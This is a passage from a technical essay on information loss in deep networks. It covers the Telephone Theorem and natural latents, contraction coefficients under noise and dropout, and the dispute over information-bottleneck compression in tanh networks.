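Wentworth developed the theorem to support the natural abstraction hypothesis, the view that the world has compact summaries that many different minds learn to use. On his account, a useful concept summarises what stays relevant at a distance. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a mouse that flees from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs have no predictable effect on the mouse, but the cat's position and direction do. The same would be true for an animal with different goals. If only a few quantities remain informative at a distance, anyone or anything predicting distant events has to rely on them, so people and machines might arrive at the same concepts.

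The evidence about machines is mixed. Jenner and colleagues cite work in which different image networks developed similar circuits and learned to classify examples in a similar order. They also cite *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which found that some features appeared in one network but not in others.

A drawback of the theorem for this purpose is that the surviving summary depends on the choice of nested layers. Wentworth later restated the idea in terms of redundancy. The rotation speed of a gear, for example, is a good summary of the gear because one can estimate it from any small patch of metal. To define redundancy in general, one erases a variable from a collection, draws a new value for it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times with different variables. Any information that remains must have been stored in more than one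 place, since otherwise erasing the variable that held it would have removed it.

The smallest example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, either can be restored from the other, so the outcome survives any number of erasures. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, a hundred erasures reduce the correlation with the original outcome to 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Information is lost more slowly when it is spread over many variables. For example, a stick's length can be measured N times, each with error σ. If each round redraws the length from the measurements and then all the measurements from the new length, the average measurement drifts by about σ√(2T/N) after T rounds. With 10,000 measurements, the drift after fifty rounds is a tenth of σ, but it keeps growing, so perfect conservation again requires infinitely many measurements.

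Wentworth argued that the information that survives resampling includes the Telephone summary for every choice of layers. Jenner and colleagues found the argument plausible but could not confirm it from his sketch.

### Natural latents

The latest version of the theory does without infinite limits. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced a type of latent whose theorems tolerate small errors, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the theory its cleanest form. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

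- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium. Either chunk reveals it, and their molecular details are otherwise unrelated.

The central theorem compares any latent Λ that satisfies mediation with any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy, and it shows that Λ determines Λ′. The exact case takes a few lines. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, the variables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Once we fix Λ, therefore, Λ′ has only one possible value. The approximate version is

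H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the information X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that either observation leaves. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* offers a short proof that uses only entropies and mutual information.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with 2,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand tosses. Knowing the second thousand leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

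A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so every other mediating latent determines it. Suppose two people make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different mediating latents. If one person's latent is natural, it is a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other kind of latent has this guarantee, because the second person could always choose X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent. This argument for shared concepts is more precise than the one the Telephone Theorem provides, but it applies only where a natural latent exists, and often none does.

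An exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. This is the same kind of constraint as in the Telephone Theorem, but here it also applies to finite chains. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain that, over T steps, almost certainly conserves one part of its state and thoroughly scrambles the rest. The conserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the first state and the last.

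The coloured shapes from the previous section show how good the approximation can be. If colour flips with probability one in a million per step and shape with probability 0.1, then after fifty steps the final object leaves 0.0008 bits of uncertainty about the original colour. Given that colour, the first and last objects share only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits, so colour is very nearly natural. If colour flips with probability 0.01 instead, the final object leaves 0.90 bits of uncertainty, and colour fails the redundancy condition badly.

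The theory has had one setback. An older definition allowed a latent to be stochastic, meaning that it could contain random noise of its own. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors of similar size. In August 2025 they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with the deterministic latent's errors at most about nine times as large, but they then found a fatal flaw in it. They published a new proof in August 2026. The theorems above start from the deterministic definition and did not depend on the flawed step.

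### Objections and replies

Critics have called the Telephone Theorem close to a tautology. Its function f is just the posterior distribution of M₀, so the theorem amounts to the claim that P(M₀|Mₙ) and P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) agree in the limit, as Jenner and colleagues put it in their appendix. The proof doesn't show that f is simple or recognisable as a quantity like temperature. The theorem holds even for a chain that preserves every detail of M₀, where the "summary" is as large as the original. The natural abstraction hypothesis, however, requires the surviving summary to be small.

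Wentworth had written that the existence of small summaries was basically proven. In his reply to the critique, *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, he called himself "a bit overexcited at the time" and accepted that a deterministic constraint need not be low-dimensional. He also defended the approach as practical, because finding quantities that two layers share means solving equations, which is usually easier than computing probability distributions over huge numbers of variables. That seems a fair argument for searching with constraints, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will find anything simple.

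Another objection is that the theorem only concerns information about M₀, however far away the observer is. The summary fₙ(Mₙ) keeps information about M₀ but may discard information about other variables. Suppose the third player in a game of telephone adds a joke and everyone afterwards repeats it perfectly. The joke reaches every later player but reveals nothing about M₀, so the summary leaves it out. A theory of generally useful concepts should include information like this. Redundancy and natural latents handle it better because they treat the variables symmetrically.

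Real processes can also seem to recover information they have lost. A listener who mishears a sentence can ask the speaker to repeat it, and someone can forget an idea, have it again years later and write it in a book. Information about the source cannot vanish and return in a Markov chain, so each layer must include everything that carries that information forward. If the speaker still remembers the sentence, that memory is part of the current layer, and the complete layer never lost the information. The same is true of whatever facts led someone to the idea twice. The theorem then still holds, but it is harder to apply, because it cannot be relied on for a layer that leaves out a memory or a second route.

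The choice of variables raises a similar difficulty for the redundancy version. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of the origin, so we can learn something about one particle's position from the other's. The redundancy can disappear if we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which favours variables that describe small regions of space. Jenner was not persuaded, since physicists routinely use the centre of mass. Within a layer of a neural network, there is even less reason to prefer one set of coordinates, although the layers themselves are a natural choice of messages.

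The two sides agree most about the problem with relying on infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so on a long enough chain it counts as noise. Jenner and colleagues argue that most interesting concepts belong to intermediate distances, like those few feet. Wentworth agreed, and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (2023) calls the reliance on infinite limits the Telephone Theorem's main shortcoming and reports that simply adding error terms gives weak results.

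### What the limit means for 30 to 100 layers

The theorem places almost no constraint on an ordinary trained network, whatever its depth. If a layer computes Mₙ₊₁ = T(Mₙ) without noise, we can take f to be T and let g leave its input unchanged. Then f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) always holds, and the shared quantity is the entire next representation. Such a network loses information only where it sends different inputs to the same output, and the theorem does not restrict which inputs those are.

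Now suppose that noise does enter at every layer, and that each layer loses the same fraction of the remaining information about some feature.

| Loss per layer | Left after 30 layers | Left after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.003% |

Every row of this table would fall to zero in an endless chain, so the theorem applies equally to a loss of 0.1% per layer and a loss of 10%. At the depth of real networks, the first leaves a feature nearly intact and the second almost completely erases it. A loss of 1% per layer falls in between, and the claim that only perfectly conserved information travels far ignores such intermediate cases.

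The first half of the proof has a counterpart for networks with finitely many layers. If a network starts with one bit about a feature, the losses over 100 layers add up to at most one bit, so at least one layer must lose 0.01 bits or less (0.033 bits for 30 layers). The appendix proposes looking for plateaus, stretches of a chain over which the information barely falls, and suggests that interesting abstractions may be found there. The guarantee is weak, because a feature that disappears at the first layer also has a plateau, at zero bits, for the remaining 99. Researchers would have to measure whether a given feature has a plateau that retains a useful amount of information, and at which layers.

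## Networks with noisy units: how width offsets depth

In 1956 John von Neumann studied how a machine could compute reliably when it is built from logic gates that have a few inputs each and sometimes give the wrong answer. His remedy was to run several copies of each computation and take a majority vote. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) summarises his conclusion that noisy gates can compute Boolean functions reliably if the circuit is made deeper.

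The effect of voting is easy to calculate for a single bit that has to cross many layers. Let each layer have n units. Every unit reads all n outputs of the layer before, takes the majority, and then has its own output flipped with probability δ. Before the flips all n units agree, so the layer fails only if more than half of them flip at once. Call the probability of that p. After L layers, a final vote gives the original bit with probability

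(1 + (1 − 2p)^L)/2.

With δ = 0.01 and fifty layers, a network with one unit per layer gives the right answer 68% of the time, as in the chain of copied bits. Three units per layer raise this to 98.5%, and five to 99.95%.

### Deleting nodes at random

In 1999, Evans and Schulman extended the rule of multiplying coefficients along a chain to networks, where a signal can travel along many paths at once. Polyanskiy and Wu later tightened the result and restated it in terms of percolation, the study of whether a path remains open through a randomly damaged grid.

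The network is represented as a directed acyclic graph starting from an input X. Each node v has a contraction coefficient η_v for the joint channel from all its inputs to its output. If a unit computes a function of its inputs and then flips the result with probability δ, its η_v is at most (1 − 2δ)². The coefficient of the whole channel from X to any set of nodes V is at most perc(V), the probability that some path from X to V survives when each node v is deleted independently with probability 1 − η_v.

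The proof removes one node at a time, starting from the end. Let W be a node that comes after everything in V, and let pa(W) be its parents, the nodes that feed into it. The noise in W depends on nothing except those parents, so the strong inequality still holds when V is known:

I(U;W|V) ≤ η_W I(U;pa(W)|V).

Adding I(U;V) to both sides and applying the chain rule gives

I(U;V,W) ≤ (1 − η_W) I(U;V) + η_W I(U;V,pa(W)).

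The survival probability satisfies the same recursion, with equality. If W is removed, which happens with probability 1 − η_W, a path must reach V. If W remains, a path need only reach V or a parent of W. Repeating this step leads back to X, where the coefficient and the survival probability are both 1.

The bound is exact when the noise consists of erasures. If each node either erases everything it receives or passes it all on, a bit sent from X arrives exactly when a path is open. For other kinds of noise, the bound can overestimate how much information arrives, because a bit can be badly garbled even when the percolation model has an open path.

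Evans and Schulman's original bound multiplies the coefficients along each path and adds up the products. For three noisy copies of one bit with δ = 0.01, it gives 3 × 0.9604 ≈ 2.88, which is useless as a bound on a fraction because a fraction cannot exceed 1. The percolation bound gives 1 − 0.0396³ ≈ 0.99994.

### One bit sent down a tree

Trees show how much redundancy is needed when intermediate nodes do not combine copies of the signal. The root holds a uniformly random bit and sends it to k children, each child sends what it received to k children of its own, and so on. Every transmission flips the bit with probability δ. An observer sees the bits at all the nodes at depth n and tries to guess the root's bit.

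Polyanskiy and Wu report the answer that Evans, Kenyon, Peres and Schulman found for the binary tree. The observer keeps an advantage over chance at unlimited depth if and only if 2(1 − 2δ)² > 1, which means a flip rate below about 14.6%. For k children the condition becomes

k(1 − 2δ)² > 1,

so three children per node tolerate 21.1% and ten tolerate 34.2%.

One direction follows from counting paths. There are kⁿ paths from the root to depth n, each with a coefficient of (1 − 2δ)²ⁿ, so the observer has at most (k(1 − 2δ)²)ⁿ bits about the root. If k(1 − 2δ)² is below 1, this bound tends to zero as n grows. A binary tree with δ = 0.2 has about 10¹⁵ nodes at depth 50, and together they carry less than a ten-millionth of a bit about the root.

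For the other direction, write the bits as +1 and −1 and add up all the nodes at depth n. Their errors are not independent, since two siblings inherit every mistake made above their parent. Even so, when r = k(1 − 2δ)² exceeds 1, the squared correlation between the sum and the root's bit never falls below

k(r − 1)/((k − 1)r).

In a binary tree with δ = 0.1 this is 0.44, enough to guess the root correctly at least 72% of the time at any depth. A single chain with the same flip rate gives 50.0007% after fifty steps. (The doubling pieces of string in the previous section form a binary tree too, with lengths in place of bits.)

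Counting paths in the same way, but back from the output, gives a limit on von Neumann's circuits. If a function depends on all m of its inputs and each gate reads only k signals, then some input lies at least log m / log k gates away from the output. At most k^ℓ paths of length ℓ lead back from the output, so when k(1 − 2δ)² is below 1, the output's information about that input tends to zero as m grows. Extra copies do not help, because each gate can still read only k of them. The result rules out reliable computation when the flip rate δ is above the threshold where k(1 − 2δ)² equals 1, but does not guarantee it below. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the largest tolerable rate is generally unknown.

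With Gaussian noise and a limit on average power, the tree has no threshold. Polyanskiy and Wu showed that rare, tall pulses, like those they used for long chains, carry some information to every depth, however low the power limit. Since η is 1 here, the path count never drops below 1.

### Noisy binary neural networks

Zhou and colleagues apply these ideas to networks of binary neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, outputs 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise, and misfires with probability δ. The layers are fully connected and no connection skips a layer. If layer ℓ has n_ℓ neurons, then

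I(X;Y_out) ≤ H(X) × ∏ [1 − (4δ(1 − δ))^n_ℓ],

where the product runs over the layers. Percolation explains the form. Since 4δ(1 − δ) = 1 − (1 − 2δ)² is the probability of deleting a neuron, each bracket is the probability that at least one neuron in a layer remains, and in a fully connected network a path survives exactly when every layer has a survivor.

Zhou and colleagues proved it another way, from a bound that holds for any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs:

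η ≤ 1 − min (Σ_y √(P(y|x)P(y|x′)))².

The minimum is over pairs of inputs x and x′, and the sum measures how much their output distributions overlap. For a layer of n neurons, the overlap is smallest when x and x′ differ in every position. Each neuron then contributes a factor of 2√(δ(1 − δ)), and squaring the product of all n factors gives (4δ(1 − δ))ⁿ.

The table shows how close majority voting comes to the bound for one fair bit, fifty layers and a flip rate of 10%.

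| Neurons per layer | Most bits the bound allows | Bits left with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 0.9993 | 0.89 |
| 21 | 0.99999998 | 0.999 |

At five neurons the bound is far too optimistic, but both columns go from almost nothing to almost everything within about twenty neurons.

Zhou and colleagues also used the inequality to bound how long n noisy memory cells can preserve one bit if some rule corrects them at regular intervals. With q = 4δ(1 − δ), they found that the time can grow no faster than (1/q)ⁿ, while voting achieves roughly (1/q)^(n/2). Polyanskiy and Wu later estimated the coefficient for n parallel bits more sharply, as 1 − q^(n/2) up to lower-order corrections in the exponent, which implies that no correction rule can improve on voting's growth rate. At δ = 0.1, adding one neuron to every layer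 multiplies the number of layers a bit can cross by about 1.7, so the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of its depth.

A similar calculation gives the smallest number of neurons that could compute anything reliably. Suppose the network may err with probability at most ε. By Fano's inequality, its output must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits about some input bit. The product in the bound is largest when all hidden layers have equal width, and the output neuron contributes its own factor of 1 − q. Solving for the total number N of hidden neurons in a network with L layers gives

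N ≥ (L − 1) log(1 − [(1 − h(ε))/(1 − q)]^(1/(L−1))) / log q.

For fifty layers, a 1% flip rate and a permitted error of 5%, the bound requires 78 hidden neurons, an average of fewer than two per layer. It requires many neurons per layer only when the noise is severe or the required accuracy is close to the best a single noisy output neuron can achieve.

Noise requires more neurons as depth increases, whereas the number needed to express a complicated function usually falls. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with parity, which asks whether the number of ones in the input is odd. For half a billion inputs, a flip rate of 37% and a permitted error of 40%, the two lower bounds cross between three and four layers. By these bounds, the best depth is four layers, with at least 61 neurons, compared with about 7 for noiseless networks of up to six layers. Both figures are lower bounds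 and the real requirements may be much higher, so the example shows the direction of the trade-off better than its size.

All this assumes that neurons misfire independently. If a whole layer sometimes flips together, majority voting fails at any width. A code that stores a bit as whether two halves of the layer agree can still work, because flipping both halves doesn't change whether they agree. Zhou and colleagues found that, at the same error rate per neuron, replacing independent noise with a small amount of this shared noise lowers their bound, so a network needs at least somewhat more neurons.

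### Dropout

Engineers also add noise to ordinary networks on purpose. In dropout, each training step sets randomly chosen coordinates of a layer to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the contraction coefficients for dropout and two related methods. For a layer of d coordinates, each dropped independently with probability δ, the coefficient is exactly

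η = 1 − δ^d.

A short argument shows why. Let X be the layer's representation, Y the version after dropout, and M the list of dropped coordinates. Telling the observer M can only help, and M is independent of both X and the source U, so

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;Y,M) = Σ P(M = m) I(U;X_m),

where X_m stands for the coordinates that remain. With probability δ^d nothing remains and that term is zero. Each of the other terms is at most I(U;X), so the total is at most (1 − δ^d) I(U;X). To see that no smaller coefficient would do, let U be a fair bit and write it into every coordinate as +1 or −1. The observer can read it from any coordinate that gets through, and misses it only when all d are gone.

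For ten coordinates and δ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.999. For 4,096 coordinates, a plausible width for a layer of a language model, it is below 1 by only about 10⁻¹²³³. The combined coefficient of a hundred such layers still rounds to 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

The coefficient describes the best-protected source, and other features in a wide layer can lose far more information to dropout. Spreading a feature over many coordinates protects it if any one of them is enough to recover it, but endangers it if all of them are needed. If δ = 0.1 and each layer rewrites a feature from whatever got through the layer before, a bit held in a single coordinate keeps 0.5% of its information after fifty layers. With three copies it keeps 95%, and with five copies 99.95%. But if ten coordinates hold independent fair bits, again as +1 or −1, losing any one of them completely hides their exclusive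 or, so a single layer of dropout leaves only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the information in that bit.

Engineers normally switch off dropout after training. The information losses described above therefore occur only during training, though they may influence which encodings the network learns.

DropConnect, a variant of dropout, deletes individual weights instead of coordinates. He et al. bound its coefficient by 1 minus the product of all the deletion probabilities in the layer. A small layer with 10 inputs and 20 outputs has 200 weights, so if each is deleted with probability one half, the bound is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰.

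### Gaussian noise in a wide layer

Suppose instead that a layer's outputs lie between −A and A, and that training adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of its d coordinates. Two Gaussian clouds of this kind, with centres a distance D apart, have a total variation distance of 1 − 2Q(D/2s), where Q is the tail probability from the earlier treatment of real-valued signals. The outputs that are hardest to confuse sit at opposite corners of the permitted cube, with every coordinate at A in one and −A in the other. Their distance is 2A√d, so

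η ≤ η_TV ≤ 1 − 2Q(A√d/s).

He et al. give a version with √(d/2) in place of √d. This factor is large enough for activations between 0 and 1 but too small for functions such as tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. With one coordinate and A = s = 1, outputs of −1 and 1 have a total variation distance of 0.68 after noise is added, but the √(d/2) version gives an upper bound of 0.52.

Widening the layer from 1 coordinate to d has the same effect on the bound as multiplying the amplitude by √d. With A = s, the earlier figures for amplitudes of 1, 2 and 3 therefore apply to layers of 1, 4 and 9 coordinates. With 16 coordinates, fifty layers could still preserve 99.7% of the information, and with 4,096 the guaranteed loss per layer is below 10⁻⁸⁹¹. The noise would have to grow in proportion to √d to keep the bound from rising.

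As with dropout, the bound for a particular feature depends on how many coordinates encode it. If only one coordinate carries information about the feature, the single-coordinate bound applies even in a layer of thousands, and the information fades as that bound requires unless some layer copies it to more coordinates.

### What the coefficients add to generalization bounds

He and colleagues wanted to use the coefficients for a different purpose, to explain why large networks do well on data they were not trained on. The generalization error is the expected difference between a network's loss on new examples and on its training set. Earlier work had bounded this error in terms of the mutual information between the trained weights and the training examples, on the reasoning that a network whose weights depend little on any one example cannot have memorised that example.

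With dropout in L layers of equal width, their refined bound is

σ√2 × average of √((1 − δ^d)^L I(Xᵢ;Θ|Yᵢ) + I(Yᵢ;Θ)).

Here Θ denotes the weights, σ measures how widely the loss can vary, and the average is over the training examples, each with an input Xᵢ and a label Yᵢ. The dropout factor multiplies only the input term. Labels do not pass through the noisy layers, so depth does not reduce their term.

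The bound falls as layers are added or made narrower. In a worked example, He and colleagues compared a small network of widths 10, 20 and 2 with one that has an extra hidden layer, and the bound was lowest when the new layer had a single unit. They attribute this partly to a crude worst-case estimate of the information in the weights and leave open how widely the advantage of deep, narrow networks holds. For layers thousands of units wide, the new factor is practically 1, so the refinement has no visible effect.

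Zhou and colleagues' inequality favours wide, shallow networks, while this one favours narrow, deep ones. The two are consistent because they are applied to different goals. A circuit designer wants the input to arrive intact, whereas a generalization bound improves when the network loses details of the training set. The bound improves just as much when the network loses information it needs to fit the data at all.

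### Can a layer without noise contract information?

An earlier paper claimed a much stronger effect, with no injected noise. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*, argued that convolutional and pooling layers contract information by themselves. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every position of an image, and pooling layers replace each small patch by a summary such as its maximum. If every layer had a coefficient below 1, the bound on generalization error would shrink exponentially with depth:

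η^(L/2) √(2σ² I(S;Θ)/n),

where S is the training set and n its size.

Zhang and colleagues consider any layer whose weight matrix has a rank lower than the dimension of its input. Such a matrix w sends some nonzero vector α to zero, so the inputs x and x + α produce the same output and nobody can recover x from it with certainty. They conclude that the layer is "noisy" and invoke Ahlswede and Gács's theorem to obtain a coefficient η below 1.

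The theorem, as Polyanskiy and Wu state it, requires more than that, because the channel must not permit communication with zero error. A deterministic layer permits it whenever two inputs lead to different outputs. Such a layer has η = 1 because it loses nothing about its own output. For example, if the input is two bits, colour and shape, a layer might output only the colour. Its weight matrix, (1, 0), has rank 1, less than the input dimension of 2, so it meets Zhang and colleagues' condition, yet it passes on the colour in full. Maximum pooling likewise fully preserves whether any pixel in a patch exceeds a given brightness. This is why He and colleagues studied networks with added noise.

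The claim also fails for a single input distribution P. A deterministic layer has η(P) = 1 unless its output is constant, because Ahlswede and Gács's graph has a separate connected component for each output value.

Requiring contraction for only one source, the final classifier that training produces, does not guarantee exponential decay. A defender might propose this because that classifier's weights carry the information about the data. A deterministic layer can lose some of the information from a given source. But if η is redefined as the fraction each layer keeps, the product over the layers is the final information divided by the initial information, and this ratio need not fall exponentially. In the example, a source made up of colour and shape drops from two bits to one at the first layer, and any number of further layers could pass the colour along without further loss.

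## The small tanh network and the dispute over compression

A network without injected noise need not lose any information about its input. But Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, described a small one that first learned its task and then seemed to spend most of its training discarding a great deal of that information. They believed this compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, or fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. The dispute that followed was mostly about what they had measured.

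### The bottleneck objective and the information plane

Tishby and colleagues had posed the information bottleneck as an optimisation problem in 1999. Given an input X and a target Y, one looks for a rule, possibly a random one, that turns X into a representation T and minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes information kept about the input, and the second rewards information about the target, weighted by β.

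Suppose X consists of two fair bits, colour and shape, and Y is the colour. Keeping both bits gives a score of 2 − β, keeping only the colour gives 1 − β, and keeping nothing gives 0. When β is above 1, keeping only the colour gives the lowest score, which is the best. When β is below 1, keeping nothing is best for this and any other task, because T cannot carry more information about Y than about X. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) reviews the continuing debate over this trade-off, including the problem that a badly chosen β prevents learning.

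The information plane plots each layer as a dot, with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. During training, a dot moves up when its layer gains information about the target and left when its layer loses information about the input. The best representations for different values of β form a curve, and no representation can lie above it.

### The 2017 experiment

The task had 12 binary inputs, so there were 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, all equally likely. The inputs stood for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, and the label depended only on features of the pattern that rotating the sphere doesn't change. This symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 groups, and a pattern's group carries all the information the input has about the label. An ideal representation would therefore need at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, compared with 12 for the full input. The labels were slightly random,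 so I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits.

The main network's layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units from input to output, and each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer. The hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around 0 and flattens out, or saturates, towards −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Each copy had its own initial weights and its own training sample, typically 85% of the patterns, and was trained for up to 10,000 epochs, or passes through the sample.

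To measure information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's activation with the bin it fell into. They then ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and computed the mutual information of the binned layer with the input and with the label.

The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input for thousands more. The narrow layers near the output compressed fastest. The 50 copies followed similar paths, and their final layers lay close to the theoretical curve.

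Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of the training method. Until about epoch 350, the average adjustment to the weights was much larger than its variation from batch to batch, so the weights drifted steadily towards lower error. After that, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights diffused almost at random among settings with low error. They argued that this diffusion raises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer, and so reduces I(X;T).

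They also used diffusion to explain why depth helps. If the time needed to remove information grows exponentially with the number of bits, several layers that each remove a few bits finish much sooner than one layer that must remove them all. In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers brought the full label information to the output within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer had not done so after 10,000.

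One of their own results already complicated the link between compression and good performance. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed most of the overfitting to compression.

### Twelve bits in every layer

Nothing in this network adds noise, so one can work out its true mutual information by counting. The input's entropy is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If different patterns always produce different activations at a layer, the layer determines the input, and

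I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = 12 − 0 = 12 bits.

Two or three units can hold 12 bits because each unit outputs a real number. Two patterns x and x′ give a unit the same weighted sum only if its weights w satisfy w·(x − x′) = 0. For each pair of patterns, the weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of the space of possible weights. There are about 8.4 million such slices, but together they have zero volume, so randomly chosen weights lie on none of them with probability 1. Since tanh is strictly increasing, different sums give different outputs, and the same argument applies at the next layer.

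The network would lose information only if training landed exactly on one of these slices. Otherwise, in every layer, I(X;T) stays at 12 bits and I(T;Y) at 0.99 bits throughout training, whether or not the network has learned its task. An information plane plotted from the true values would therefore show every layer at the same fixed point.

Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved a more general result in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*. If the inputs have a continuous distribution and the units apply tanh or a similar function, I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. If there are only finitely many inputs, the bottleneck objective is finite but piecewise constant. It changes only when a change in the weights gives two inputs the same representation or separates two that shared one. Its gradient is therefore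 zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

They also objected that the objective, like mutual information, does not depend on how the information is encoded. Suppose a single output takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with equal probability. One network assigns the first two values to class A and the last two to class B, while another alternates A, B, A, B. Both get the same score for any β. Yet thresholding the output at 1/2 identifies the class perfectly in the first network and does no better than chance in the second.

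### Rounding as added noise

The decline that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured must therefore come from the bins. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues showed how this happens with a single hidden unit in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They multiply a Gaussian input of variance 1 by a weight, apply tanh, and bin the result. The table applies their formula to several weights and two bin sizes. Its last column is for a ReLU unit, which outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

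| Weight | tanh, 30 bins | tanh, 3,000 bins | ReLU, same bin width as the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits | 9.3 bits | 1.1 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |

The true mutual information is infinite in every cell. As the weight grows, the binned value for tanh rises and then falls, because a large weight pushes nearly all inputs into the two outermost bins, leaving little more than one bit of information. The value for ReLU keeps rising, because half of the activations spread over more and more bins. Weights tend to grow during training. A tanh network starts with small weights, which make it nearly linear, and must enlarge them to compute anything more complicated.

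Rounding to one of 30 bins shifts an activation by up to 0.033, which blurs it about as much as random noise of that size. Activations of 0.95 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, so they count as identical in the measurement, although the next layer receives two different numbers. The blur comes from the measurement, and its size depends on the bin width the researcher chooses.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues demonstrated this on the 2017 network in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). As they shrank the bins, the curves approached 12 bits and flattened. Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training, and only the smallest ones near the output lost any information, very late. Compression also disappeared from most layers when Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly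 in the weighted sum instead of in the activation, which makes the bins narrower where tanh is flat.

When noise is added to measure information, the result can differ even between two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a linear network multiplies its Gaussian input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. But if w₁ starts at 1 and the measurement adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the hidden unit, the measured information falls from 3.3 bits to 0.5. Both networks do equally well on new data, so in this example the measured information is unrelated to generalization.

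### Saturation, random training and irrelevant inputs

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the original curves with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. The ReLU layers had no compression phase, and their measured information about the input only rose. Larger networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator. An activation function that saturates more gently than tanh gave modest compression, and a smoothed version of ReLU gave none.

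Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression. Full-batch gradient descent computes every update from the whole training set, so nothing is random after the initial weights are set. Tanh networks trained this way still compressed about as much as before. The change from drift to diffusion also occurred in ReLU networks that did not compress. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Diffusion increases the variety of weights across many training runs, but H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the input for one fixed set of weights, and more varied weights across runs don't generally imply more of that uncertainty.

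Compression also did not consistently accompany good performance. Of two linear networks that did not compress, one generalized well and the other overfitted badly. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted.

Saxe and colleagues also trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the target. They calculated the information in its hidden layer by assuming a fixed amount of noise. Total information about the input did not fall. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while information about the relevant ones increased. A plot of total information would not have shown this selective loss, which happened without a separate compression phase.

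### Why estimates can appear to break the data processing inequality

Researchers have sometimes measured more information about the input in a later layer than in an earlier one, which the data processing inequality forbids for a Markov chain. Binning can produce this effect even when the input is a single fair bit. If the first layer encodes the bit as 0.01 or 0.05, both values fall into the bin from 0 to 0.067, so the binned first layer carries no information about the bit. If the second layer then computes tanh(100h − 3), the two values become −0.96 and 0.96, which fall into different bins, and the estimate rises from 0 bits to 1.

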